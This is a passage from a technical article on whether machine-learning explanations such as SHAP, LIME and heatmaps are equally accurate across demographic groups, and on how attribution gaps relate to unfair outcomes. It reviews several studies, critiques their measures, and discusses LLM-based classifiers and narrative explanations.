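With β = 100, an attribution of 0.05 barely changes, while one of 0.001 falls to about 0.0001. As the number of cases grows, β must increase fast enough to remove the error from smoothing, but slowly enough to keep the corrections reliable. If a feature is completely irrelevant, the usual interval may fail, so the method sets a minimum width, which can make the interval wider than necessary.

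The method assumes that any combination of different people's feature values could occur in the data. This assumption fails if some combinations are impossible, such as a ten-year-old with a pension. The method's guarantees also apply only to large samples, so they offer little reassurance for a group of 25.

These intervals describe a whole population. Applying the method separately to men and women would not give a valid comparison, because each group would serve as its own reference population, which can remove real gaps or create false ones. Whitehouse and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other smooth summaries of SHAP values, which would include a group's mean squared SHAP value calculated with the whole population as the reference. They leave open how to handle summaries that aren't smooth.

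## Are the explanations equally accurate for every group?

An attribution gap can be much larger than its margin of error and still come from the explainer, the method that computes the attributions. Many explainers approximate a complicated classifier with a simpler model. If the simpler model fits one group badly, that group's attributions will be wrong no matter how many members the group has.

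### How an explainer creates a gap

Suppose a classifier gives everyone a score equal to a feature x, capped at 10. The majority has 900 people, half with x = 0 and half with x = 10. The minority has 100 people, half with x = 10 and half with x = 20. An analyst explains the scores by fitting one straight line to all 1,000 people.

| x | People | Actual score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
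| 0 | 450 majority | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 450 majority, 50 minority | 10 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 50 minority | 10 | 16.6 |

The line is off by 1.0 point on average for the majority and 4.0 for the minority. Its slope is 0.79 and the groups' average values of x differ by 10, so the attribution gap for x is 7.9 points. But the groups' average scores differ by only 5 points, so the other 2.9 points of the gap come from the explainer.

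This excess equals the difference between the groups' average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the same result for the demographic parity difference. Someone who judges a classifier by a simple imitation of it can therefore see a disparity that doesn't exist or miss one that does. But equal average errors don't guarantee equal accuracy, because overestimates and underestimates within a group can cancel out.

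LIME fits a separate line for each case, so the majority can't dominate the fit in the same way. The line can still be inaccurate where the score bends sharply, as it does here at x = 10. A group with more cases near such bends will get less accurate explanations.

### Two fidelity gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues measure fidelity by how well an explanation reproduces the classifier's output, for example the share of cases in which both give the same yes-or-no answer. Write F for the fidelity over everyone, F_g for the fidelity in group g, and K for the number of groups. The two gaps are

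$$\Delta = \max_g\,(F - F_g), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{g<h}\lvert F_g - F_h\rvert$$

One measure of unequal fidelity is how far the worst-explained group falls below the overall fidelity. Another is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. If an explanation agrees with the classifier for 95% of 900 majority members and 75% of 100 minority members, its overall fidelity is 93%. The first measure is then 18 percentage points and the second is 20.

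Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network and a logistic regression model on each of four datasets. The datasets were Adult and records of whether 20,427 law students passed the bar exam, whether 21,139 intensive care patients died and whether 6,150 defendants reoffended. The researchers compared men with women in Adult and the patient data, and racial groups in the student and defendant data.

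They tested four explainers. LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions. A generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and a small decision tree each imitate the whole classifier. The table shows the gaps for the neural networks in percentage points, with the worst group's shortfall first and the average difference between groups second.

| Dataset | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
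|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Law students | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Patients | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Defendants | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% on every dataset, but its fidelity for one group of law students was 21 points below the average. With logistic regression, the gaps were mostly smaller and never exceeded 4.5 points.

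The worst-explained group isn't always the minority. With two groups, the first gap equals the second multiplied by the better-explained group's share of the data. For LIME on Adult, that share works out to a third, which matches women's share of the dataset, so the explanations were worse for men, the majority. This is probably because the classifier predicts "no" for most women, so an explanation that nearly always predicts "no" will usually match its predictions for them.

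The AUC is less sensitive to this problem because it measures how well the explanation ranks the classifier's "yes" cases above its "no" cases. By AUC, the gap between men and women was 3.0 points instead of 20.6. For the patients, however, a decision tree imitating logistic regression had a larger gap in AUC (8.1 points) than in accuracy (1.2 points).

SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because additivity guarantees that its attributions have the right total. Additivity doesn't guarantee that the total is divided correctly among the features. In the earlier disease model, giving fever all 60 points and cough none would produce the same total as the correct 30 each. A zero gap on this measure therefore isn't evidence that SHAP's attributions are accurate in both groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some features, as analysts often do to make explanations readable,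 SHAP had gaps too. On the patient data, both SHAP and LIME had larger gaps with fewer features.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to improve LIME with a method called Just Train Twice. It fits LIME's linear model once, finds the examples the model gets wrong, and fits it again with extra weight on those examples. For neural networks, this reduced the AUC gaps on three datasets but not on the defendant dataset. Some gaps of 1–2 points remained.

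For decision trees, the researchers repeated members of the smaller groups in the training data until all groups were the same size. This did not consistently reduce the gaps, and it substantially increased one of them.

They also tried changing the classifier, training a fairer network for the law students that narrowed the difference in predicted pass rates from 14 to 9 points. The decision tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its AUC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When they narrowed the difference in pass rates to about 1 point, the network predicted a pass for over 99% of students, which made it easy to imitate but of little use.

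For the patients, they kept only ten features that contained almost no information about sex. The accuracy gaps for the GAM and the decision tree fell to 0.6 points or less, but the decision tree still had AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points. Only about 3% of this classifier's predictions were positive, which makes the AUC unreliable.

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer to estimate the practical effect of fidelity gaps. Larger gaps led to larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. They estimate that, out of 60,000 applicants a year, more than 200 would get the wrong decision because of unequal explanations. This estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that explanations influence admissions officers as they influenced people in experiments on a different task.

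### Stability, consistency and sparsity

An explanation can reproduce the classifier's output and still be unreliable in other ways. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared explanations between groups on five measures. They used logistic regression and neural networks, six explainers and three datasets (German Credit, COMPAS and Portuguese students).

| Property | What they measured | Significant differences between groups |
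|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to coefficients | Overlap between the explanation's top five features and those with the largest coefficients (logistic regression only) | 2 of 18 tests |
| Fidelity to predictions | Change in the predicted probability after adding small random noise to all but the top five features | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the explanation after adding small random noise to every feature | 5 of 36 |
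| Consistency | Change in the explanation after running the explainer again on the same case | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with an attribution above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

Of the 162 tests, 30 (18.5%) were significant. Differences were significant in 33% of the tests for integrated gradients, 30% for SHAP and 11% for LIME. SHAP did worse than LIME here, although it had no gap on the measure used by Balagopalan and colleagues. Differences in stability and in fidelity to predictions were more common with neural networks.

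Chance alone would produce at most about eight significant results on average, so some of the disparities are probably real. But the tests can't show which ones. Each test compares only five averages per group, from five random splits of the data, so the smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.008. No result could pass a Bonferroni correction for 162 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0003.

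Some measures can also show a difference between groups when the explanations are equally good. In the earlier risk score example, a defendant with an average number of convictions correctly gets a SHAP value of zero for convictions, even if that feature has the largest coefficient. A measure that compares attributions with the coefficients would count this as an error, and groups with different feature values would have different error rates. The two significant results on this measure were for SHAP and integrated gradients, which both depend on a person's feature values. Plain gradients, which follow the coefficients in logistic regression, showed no difference.

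The prediction-based measure has a similar weakness. The same change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 95%, so a group with more uncertain predictions will seem to have worse explanations.

Dai and colleagues caution that unequal sparsity isn't necessarily a fault. If a classifier uses more features for one group, accurate explanations for that group will be longer, and shortening them would reduce their fidelity. A comparison of explanations should reveal this difference.

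### Evidence from language models

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They tested six explainers on five language models, the largest being RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million parameters. One of their datasets, GECO, contains pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "he" and "she", and the task is to identify the gender. Explanation quality differed between male and female sentences by a statistically significant amount in 72.4% of the 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explainer, quality measure and training run. In 54.8% of the combinations, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

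Dhaini and colleagues then trained two models from scratch on GECO alone, and more than 80% of the runs still had significant differences. They conclude that explainers contribute to the disparities, because neither biased training data nor earlier training could be the cause. However, a model can treat the genders differently even after learning from perfectly balanced data. For example, it could check for female words and classify everything else as male. Deleting "she" would change its answer but deleting "he" would not, so accurate explanations would differ between the female and male sentences.

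Comparing explainers on the same model gives better evidence. For RoBERTa on GECO, LIME and SHAP explanations almost always differed in complexity between male and female sentences, while most gradient-based explanations rarely did. The explainer must account for at least part of that contrast. Fidelity, though, was often higher for the same gender across explainers on a given model, which suggests that this difference comes from the model.

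### Which causes matter most?

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues simulated four possible causes of fidelity gaps. They generated 20,000 cases with two groups, trained logistic regression models and neural networks, and explained them with LIME. For each cause, the table gives the largest average difference in fidelity between the groups.

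| Cause | What they varied | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | How differently a feature relates to the outcome in the two groups | 27.6 points |
| Covariate shift | How much of one group's range of feature values the training data cover | 4.5 points |
| Limited sample | One group's share of the training data, from 5% to 50% | 1.6 points |
| Omitted variable | How strongly a feature missing from the model affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

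Concept shift had by far the largest effect, and all four maximums came from neural networks. In the strongest version, a feature raised the outcome score by 0.5 per unit in one group and lowered it by 1.5 in the other. The 27.6-point gap arose when the network did not receive group membership as an input, and the gap was 5.9 points when it did. The other features in this simulation largely reveal the group, so the network could probably infer it, but only with a complicated rule that a straight line describes poorly.

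Logistic regression never had a gap above 0.6 points under concept shift, but that doesn't make it the better model. It couldn't learn the opposite relationships in the two groups, so its explanations accurately described a rule that fit one group badly.

Limited data had surprisingly little effect. For networks that weren't given group membership, the gap was about 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Networks that were given it had larger gaps, which shrank as the group's share grew. However, the four causes aren't strictly comparable, because the largest gap for each depends on how strong Mhasawade and colleagues made that cause.

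Some of these patterns reversed on Adult. Leaving out group membership under concept shift increased the neural network's gap in the simulation, but on Adult it reduced the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points. Leaving out nationality, a relevant feature, also reduced the gap instead of increasing it. Both Adult gaps under concept shift are far below the 20.6 points that Balagopalan and colleagues found with the same dataset, explainer and measure, so details of training also affect the gap.

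Errors can also depend on feature values rather than on group membership. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports this pattern in explanations written by language models. Certain feature values triggered errors, and these values were more common in some groups. Similarly, the straight line in the opening example is most inaccurate at x = 20, a value that only minority members have. Comparing fidelity between people with similar feature values would help identify this cause.

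### What the 2026 survey adds

In their survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard distinguish three sources of unfair explanations. The classifier may have learned different patterns for different groups, the explainer may describe the classifier inaccurately, or people in some groups may find it harder to act on an accurate explanation. They point out that no existing measure tests whether groups can understand and use their explanations equally well.

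Some of the survey's claims don't match the papers it cites. It credits Begley and colleagues with showing that SHAP and LIME explanations of healthcare predictions were less accurate and less stable for minority patients. That paper's experiments used the Adult and COMPAS datasets to divide unfair outcomes among features, not to measure the quality of explanations. The survey relies on this citation for its account of how sparse data lead to worse explanations for minorities. The account is plausible, but the simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues gives it only limited support.

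The survey also describes an experiment on reoffending data in which the result depended on the explainer. SHAP alone showed no significant difference in stability between groups (p = 0.96), but the average of SHAP and LIME explanations did (p = 0.002). Popoola and Sheppard see this as a reason to combine explainers, and cite Mhasawade and colleagues for the idea that a combination can reveal what each explainer misses. But Mhasawade and colleagues tested only LIME. The difference in the average probably comes from LIME, whose explanations also vary because of random sampling. Reporting results for SHAP and LIME separately would show whether this is so.

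### Checking an attribution gap

An analyst should report each group's fidelity beside every attribution gap, with a margin of error. For LIME, this means comparing the local model's output with the classifier's, preferably measuring the size of the error as well as whether the two agree on the decision. For SHAP, checking the total of the attributions is pointless, but an analyst can test the explainer on a model with a known rule, using each group's real feature values.

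The next step is to repeat the comparison with a second explainer, using the same people, the same score scale and, if both methods use one, the same reference population. LIME's coefficients measure how steeply the score changes, so for numeric features the analyst should multiply them by the feature's distance from its reference mean before comparing them with SHAP values. Where the explainers disagree, dividing the data into regions with fewer interactions may help, as described earlier. People can manipulate attribution summaries, so auditors should control the data and settings themselves.

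Suppose a comparison of men and women gives these results for income, after putting both explainers on the same scale:

| Result | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution, LIME | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| LIME's agreement with the classifier | 95% | 78% |
| Mean absolute attribution, SHAP | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The analyst shouldn't present LIME's estimate that income matters much more for women as a fact about the classifier, because LIME's explanations are less accurate for women and SHAP shows almost no gap. If LIME had been equally accurate for both groups and SHAP had shown a similar gap, the explainer would be a less likely cause of the gap.

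Agreement between explainers doesn't prove that their explanations are accurate, because they can share a weakness. LIME and interventional SHAP, for example, both rely on the classifier's output for artificial combinations of feature values. *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, the study of diabetic eye disease, used two heatmap methods and found with both that explanations varied about as much within one demographic group as within another, so the result is less likely to depend on the method. But heatmaps can be equally consistent in every group and still highlight the wrong part of the eye, so the study would also need to measure their fidelity.

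## Do differences in explanations go together with unfair outcomes?

Two groups can have equal outcomes, such as the same rate of positive predictions or the same rate of errors, even when the classifier's reasons differ between them. Outcomes can also be unequal when the reasons are the same.

| Explanations | Outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Equal | A lender scores income alone. Men and women earn the same and repay equally often. |
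| Similar | Unequal | The rule from Dwork's example selects finance students as bright. It selects the same share of each group but is wrong far more often about minority students. |
| Different | Equal | A lender judges men by credit score and women by employment history, and approves both at the same rate. |
| Different | Unequal | A hiring model recommends every man and no women. |

If two groups' complete sets of SHAP values match, their average predictions match too. Error rates can still differ, as they do for the finance rule, because SHAP values contain no information about whether the predictions are right.

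Explanations can also match between groups even though approval rates differ, if the comparison covers only similar people. This happens in the earlier example, where the classifier scores everyone by income and men earn more.

Two groups can have different explanations but equal outcomes when the gaps between their attributions cancel out. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), which concerns medical images, measures this with a cancellation ratio, the share of the total attribution gap that disappears when the signed gaps are added up. Suppose one feature favours men by 0.30 and another favours women by 0.25. The gaps total 0.55, but the scores differ by only 0.05, so 0.50 of the 0.55 cancels out, a ratio of 91%. A low ratio doesn't prove fairness, because the ratio is also low when every feature favours the same group.

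### Training for one kind of fairness and measuring the other

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, tested how the two kinds of fairness affect each other. They measured procedural fairness with GPF_FAE, their earlier test of whether similar people from two groups get similar explanations. They measured distributive fairness, meaning fairness of outcomes, by the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

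The researchers trained small neural networks on six real datasets and a simulated one. For three of the real datasets (Bank, Default and KDD), they first resampled the data to make the groups' outcomes less equal. For each dataset, they trained one network only to predict well and another with an added penalty for differences between each person's explanation and that of the most similar member of the other group. The penalty used gradients instead of SHAP values, which would take too long to recompute throughout training.

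| Dataset | GPF_FAE, ordinary | GPF_FAE, with penalty | Outcome gap, ordinary | Outcome gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 | 0.747 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Bank | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.150 | 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 0.619 | 0.982 | 0.239 | 0.261 |
| Default | 0.000 | 0.938 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| KDD | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.104 | 0.026 |
| LSAT | 0.422 | 0.808 | 0.201 | 0.063 |
| Simulated | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.336 | 0.222 |

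Making the explanations more alike reduced the average outcome gap from 0.191 to 0.122, while average accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. On COMPAS, however, the outcome gap grew slightly.

If GPF_FAE were used to screen the ordinary networks, only the COMPAS and LSAT networks would pass, because a value of 0.05 or less counts as unfair. Yet these two had larger outcome gaps than four of the five networks that failed.

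Wang, Huang and colleagues then did the reverse and used three established methods to reduce the outcome gap. All three worked, but GPF_FAE stayed near zero on most datasets, and the COMPAS and LSAT networks no longer passed. SHAP values showed that this was because the networks had started to use the protected attribute in favour of the disadvantaged group.

Suppose men score 6 points higher than women on average because the score rises with income and men earn more. Adding 6 points to every woman's score makes the averages equal, but a woman now scores 6 points more than a man with the same income. Wang, Huang and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the coefficient of the protected attribute in a logistic regression. With a coefficient of zero, similar people got similar explanations but the outcome gap remained. As the coefficient moved in favour of the disadvantaged group, the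 outcome gap shrank and then grew again, while GPF_FAE kept falling.

They describe such a model as unfair in its process. Whether it is unfair depends on why the data differ. If the records understate women's income, as in one scenario of the SHAP tutorial, a bonus for women corrects that error, but GPF_FAE would still flag it.

They also tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the model. They created unbiased data by transforming the real datasets to remove information about the protected attribute, and unfair models by reversing the penalty so that training rewarded different explanations for similar people.

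| Data | Model's process | Outcome gap across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Fair | 0.002–0.053 |
| Biased | Fair | 0.004–0.261 |
| Unbiased | Unfair | 0.124–0.466 |
| Biased | Unfair | 0.146–0.342 |

Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's process affects outcomes more than bias in the data does. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because they chose how strongly to push the models towards unfairness. On COMPAS, the outcome gap was 0.261 with a fair process and 0.284 with an unfair one, so nearly all of the gap came from the data.

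### Explanations as bias detectors

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, examined ordinary classifiers rather than ones trained to be fair or unfair. Their pipeline explains a sample of predictions from each group, averages the attributions within each group and compares the averages. They applied it to random forests that predict income from the Adult dataset and from 2023 census data for California and Louisiana. They usually sampled 100 people per group for each type of outcome.

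The table shows the gaps in the rate of high-income predictions and in the average attribution of the protected attribute. Positive numbers favour men or White people. The attributions cover only people whom the classifier predicted to have high incomes.

| Data and comparison | Outcome gap | LIME gap | SHAP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, sex | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
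| Louisiana, sex | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| Adult, race | 0.099 | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| California, race | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Louisiana, race | 0.261 | 0.095 | 0.085 |

Louisiana has the largest outcome gaps and the largest attribution gaps in favour of men and White people, which supports Papanikou and colleagues' view that the two tend to appear together. But on the Adult dataset, LIME shows almost no attribution gap by race, and SHAP shows one in favour of Black people, although the classifier predicts high incomes more often for White people.

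The result differed again with a third method, DiCE, which looks for a small change to a person's features that would reverse the prediction. Among people in the Adult dataset with low predicted incomes, DiCE changed race 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for White people.

Papanikou and colleagues checked the methods by replacing features with their averages, starting with those each method ranked most important. For all three methods, this lowered the predicted probability faster than replacing features in a random order. This suggests that the rankings are useful overall, but it doesn't show which method is right about race, because the test doesn't compare groups.

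Explaining only positive predictions also weakens the link to outcomes. If the explained score is the yes-or-no decision, everyone in the sample has the same score, so the SHAP gaps between groups add up to zero across all features. If the score is a probability, the gaps add up to the difference between the groups' average probabilities among people with a positive prediction. Neither sum equals the gap in the rate of positive predictions. Explaining everyone in each group would fix this.

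The results also depended on the choice of summary. On Adult, the mean absolute LIME attribution of sex was almost the same for men and women, but the signed means showed that sex raised men's scores and lowered women's.

Papanikou and colleagues also retrained the classifiers without the protected attribute. Removing sex cut the outcome gap between men and women from 0.256 to 0.129 in Louisiana and from 0.108 to 0.064 in California, but only from 0.165 to 0.152 on Adult, where the attributions of marital status and relationship increased. Adult's relationship feature identifies husbands and wives. The newer Louisiana and California datasets don't have this feature, which may explain why removing sex reduced their gaps more. Removing race from Adult barely changed the racial gap, which went from 0.099 to 0.102.

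### Could averaged heatmaps have shown a difference?

The study of diabetic eye disease, *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, found a large outcome gap but apparently similar explanations. The network detected 77% of diseased images from patients of Indian origin but only 54% of those from Caucasian patients. The researchers averaged the heatmaps of correctly classified images within each of five ethnic groups. They scored the similarity of each pair of average heatmaps from 0 to 1, then averaged each group's four scores. The group averages ranged from 0.89 to 0.92 with one heatmap method and from 0.85 to 0.88 with the other.

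The variation of 0.03 therefore measures how much the groups' scores vary, not how much their explanations differ. If every pair of groups had a similarity of only 0.5, all five scores would be 0.5 and the variation would be zero. How far the scores fall below 1 is more informative, but judging that distance requires a baseline, such as the similarity between two random halves of the same group.

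Averaging also removed most of the detail. With the first method, the similarity between individual heatmaps and their own group's average was only 0.53 to 0.57, far below the similarity between the groups' averages. Suppose the network relies on the left side of the retina in half of one group's images and on the right side in the rest, but on both sides equally in every image from another group. The two average heatmaps would be identical. Each heatmap cell also covered 32 × 32 pixels of a 512 × 512 pixel image, which could hide differences between small lesions.

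Using only correctly classified images can also hide a difference between groups. Here it excluded the misclassified images that produced the outcome gap, which were 46% of diseased images from Caucasian patients and 23% of those from patients of Indian origin.

The outcome gap may also simply reflect differences in disease severity. The mildest grade, which is harder to see, made up 46% of the diseased images from Caucasian patients but 31% of those from patients of Indian origin. A network that used the same evidence for everyone could therefore miss disease more often in Caucasian patients. Among correctly classified images of the mildest grade, the similarity scores varied more, from 0.79 to 0.87. The study shows that average heatmaps can look alike despite a large outcome gap, but it does not establish that the network uses the same evidence for every group.

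### Hate speech classifiers

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* compares a classifier's attributions with human judgement on HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts in which people marked the words that justified their labels. It scores how well the attributions rank the marked words above the others, then averages the scores by the group each post targets. The explanation gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages.

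With integrated gradients, the reported gap was 0.08 for BERT, an older language model, and 0.06 for its successor RoBERTa. It fell to 0.03 when the researchers also trained RoBERTa to predict the marked words and to make it hard for a second network to guess the targeted group from RoBERTa's internal activations. In a separate comparison, predicting the words reduced the gap only from 0.058 to 0.052, while hiding the group reduced it to 0.036. Using both reduced it to 0.030 and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.3%.

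The size of the improvement is uncertain because some of the numbers conflict. For example, BERT's group averages run from 0.47 to 0.58, a gap of 0.11 rather than 0.08. The main results also compare the explanation gap with overall accuracy, not with each group's error rate, so they don't show whether worse explanations accompany worse outcomes. A closer match with human judgement also doesn't prove that the classifier uses the marked words.

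Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested the link to outcomes more directly. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion and replaced the group word, for example "black" with "white". They checked whether the original word had a large attribution when replacing it changed the prediction a lot.

Within one model, the best explanation methods were good at identifying which predictions relied on bias. For 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the half with the largest attributions for racial words changed by 5.02 percentage points on average, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Some agreement is expected because the attributions and the prediction changes both reflect the model's response to the same words. A much larger language model did worse when asked to identify the biased predictions. Those it flagged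 changed by 4.42 points and the rest by 2.35.

Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Replacing the group words in a validation set and measuring the change directly was more reliable and often needed less computation. When fairness was measured by differences in error rates between groups, neither approach ranked the models better than chance.

Penalising large attributions for group words during training consistently reduced the differences in false negative rates. But it could make explanations worse at detecting bias afterwards, especially when both the training and the bias check used attention, a measure of how strongly the model links words. An auditor should therefore use a different explanation method from the one used in training.

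### Language models as classifiers

In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Qwen3-32B to predict which intensive care patients would die and to name three key factors for each prediction. The table shows the difference between groups in the share of deaths the model missed, and how similar the groups' factors were (1 means identical).

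| Comparison | Gap in missed deaths | Similarity of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 and older | 0.180 | 0.966 |
| White and other | 0.084 | 0.998 |
| Men and women | 0.083 | 0.996 |
| White and Black | 0.058 | 0.995 |
| White and Asian | 0.008 | 0.991 |

Age has the largest outcome gap and the least similar factors, but among the other four comparisons, a larger outcome gap goes with more similar factors. Zhang and colleagues treat gaps above 0.05 as significant. Someone who investigated only comparisons with a similarity below 0.99 would find the age gap but miss three other significant gaps. The result for Asian patients is uncertain because the test set had only 154 of them, of whom roughly 22 would have died at the overall death rate.

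The factors come from the model's own output, not from an attribution method, and may not reflect the information it used. When Zhang and colleagues told the model not to rely on age, sex or ethnicity, the factors became more similar in all five comparisons, but the gap in missed deaths widened in two of them.

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used Llama models to predict housing placements for homeless people. In some prompts, they stressed the most predictive feature, a client's best earlier placement. For one fine-tuned model, this reduced the largest gap between any group's true positive rate and the overall rate from 0.209 to 0.157. When the prompt also included summaries of caseworkers' notes, stressing the same feature increased the gap from 0.097 to 0.470. The dataset has 471 clients, with about 70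 in the test set, so chance could account for much of this. Still, the results give no reason to expect that relying more on a feature always affects fairness in the same way.

Written explanations can differ even when the decision and the attributions stay the same. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gave language models the SHAP values of people whom a classifier had rejected and asked for plain-language explanations. The classifier had never received the protected attributes. When the prompt revealed them, some groups that have historically faced discrimination got less explanation or a more negative tone. Withholding the attributes mostly removed these differences. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, also found group differences in the length, tone and hedging of models' justifications. The difference in length was 5.9 times as large for one model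 as for another. An audit of written explanations can therefore find a problem in the writing rather than in the classifier.

### Using attribution gaps to screen for unfairness

These results are evidence against using attribution gaps as the main test for unfair outcomes. Screening for attribution gaps would have missed large outcome gaps in the COMPAS, LSAT and intensive care experiments. It could also flag a model whose outcomes are equal across groups. Comparing rates of positive predictions is simpler and needs only the predictions and group labels, which measuring an attribution gap also requires. Comparing error rates requires the true outcomes, which attributions can't replace.

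Attributions are more useful once the outcomes are known. If average predictions differ, SHAP gaps show which features account for the difference. If the averages are equal, large gaps in opposite directions can point to people affected in ways the average doesn't show, as in the SHAP tutorial. For single predictions, a large attribution for a group word is a good reason to replace the word and see whether the decision changes.
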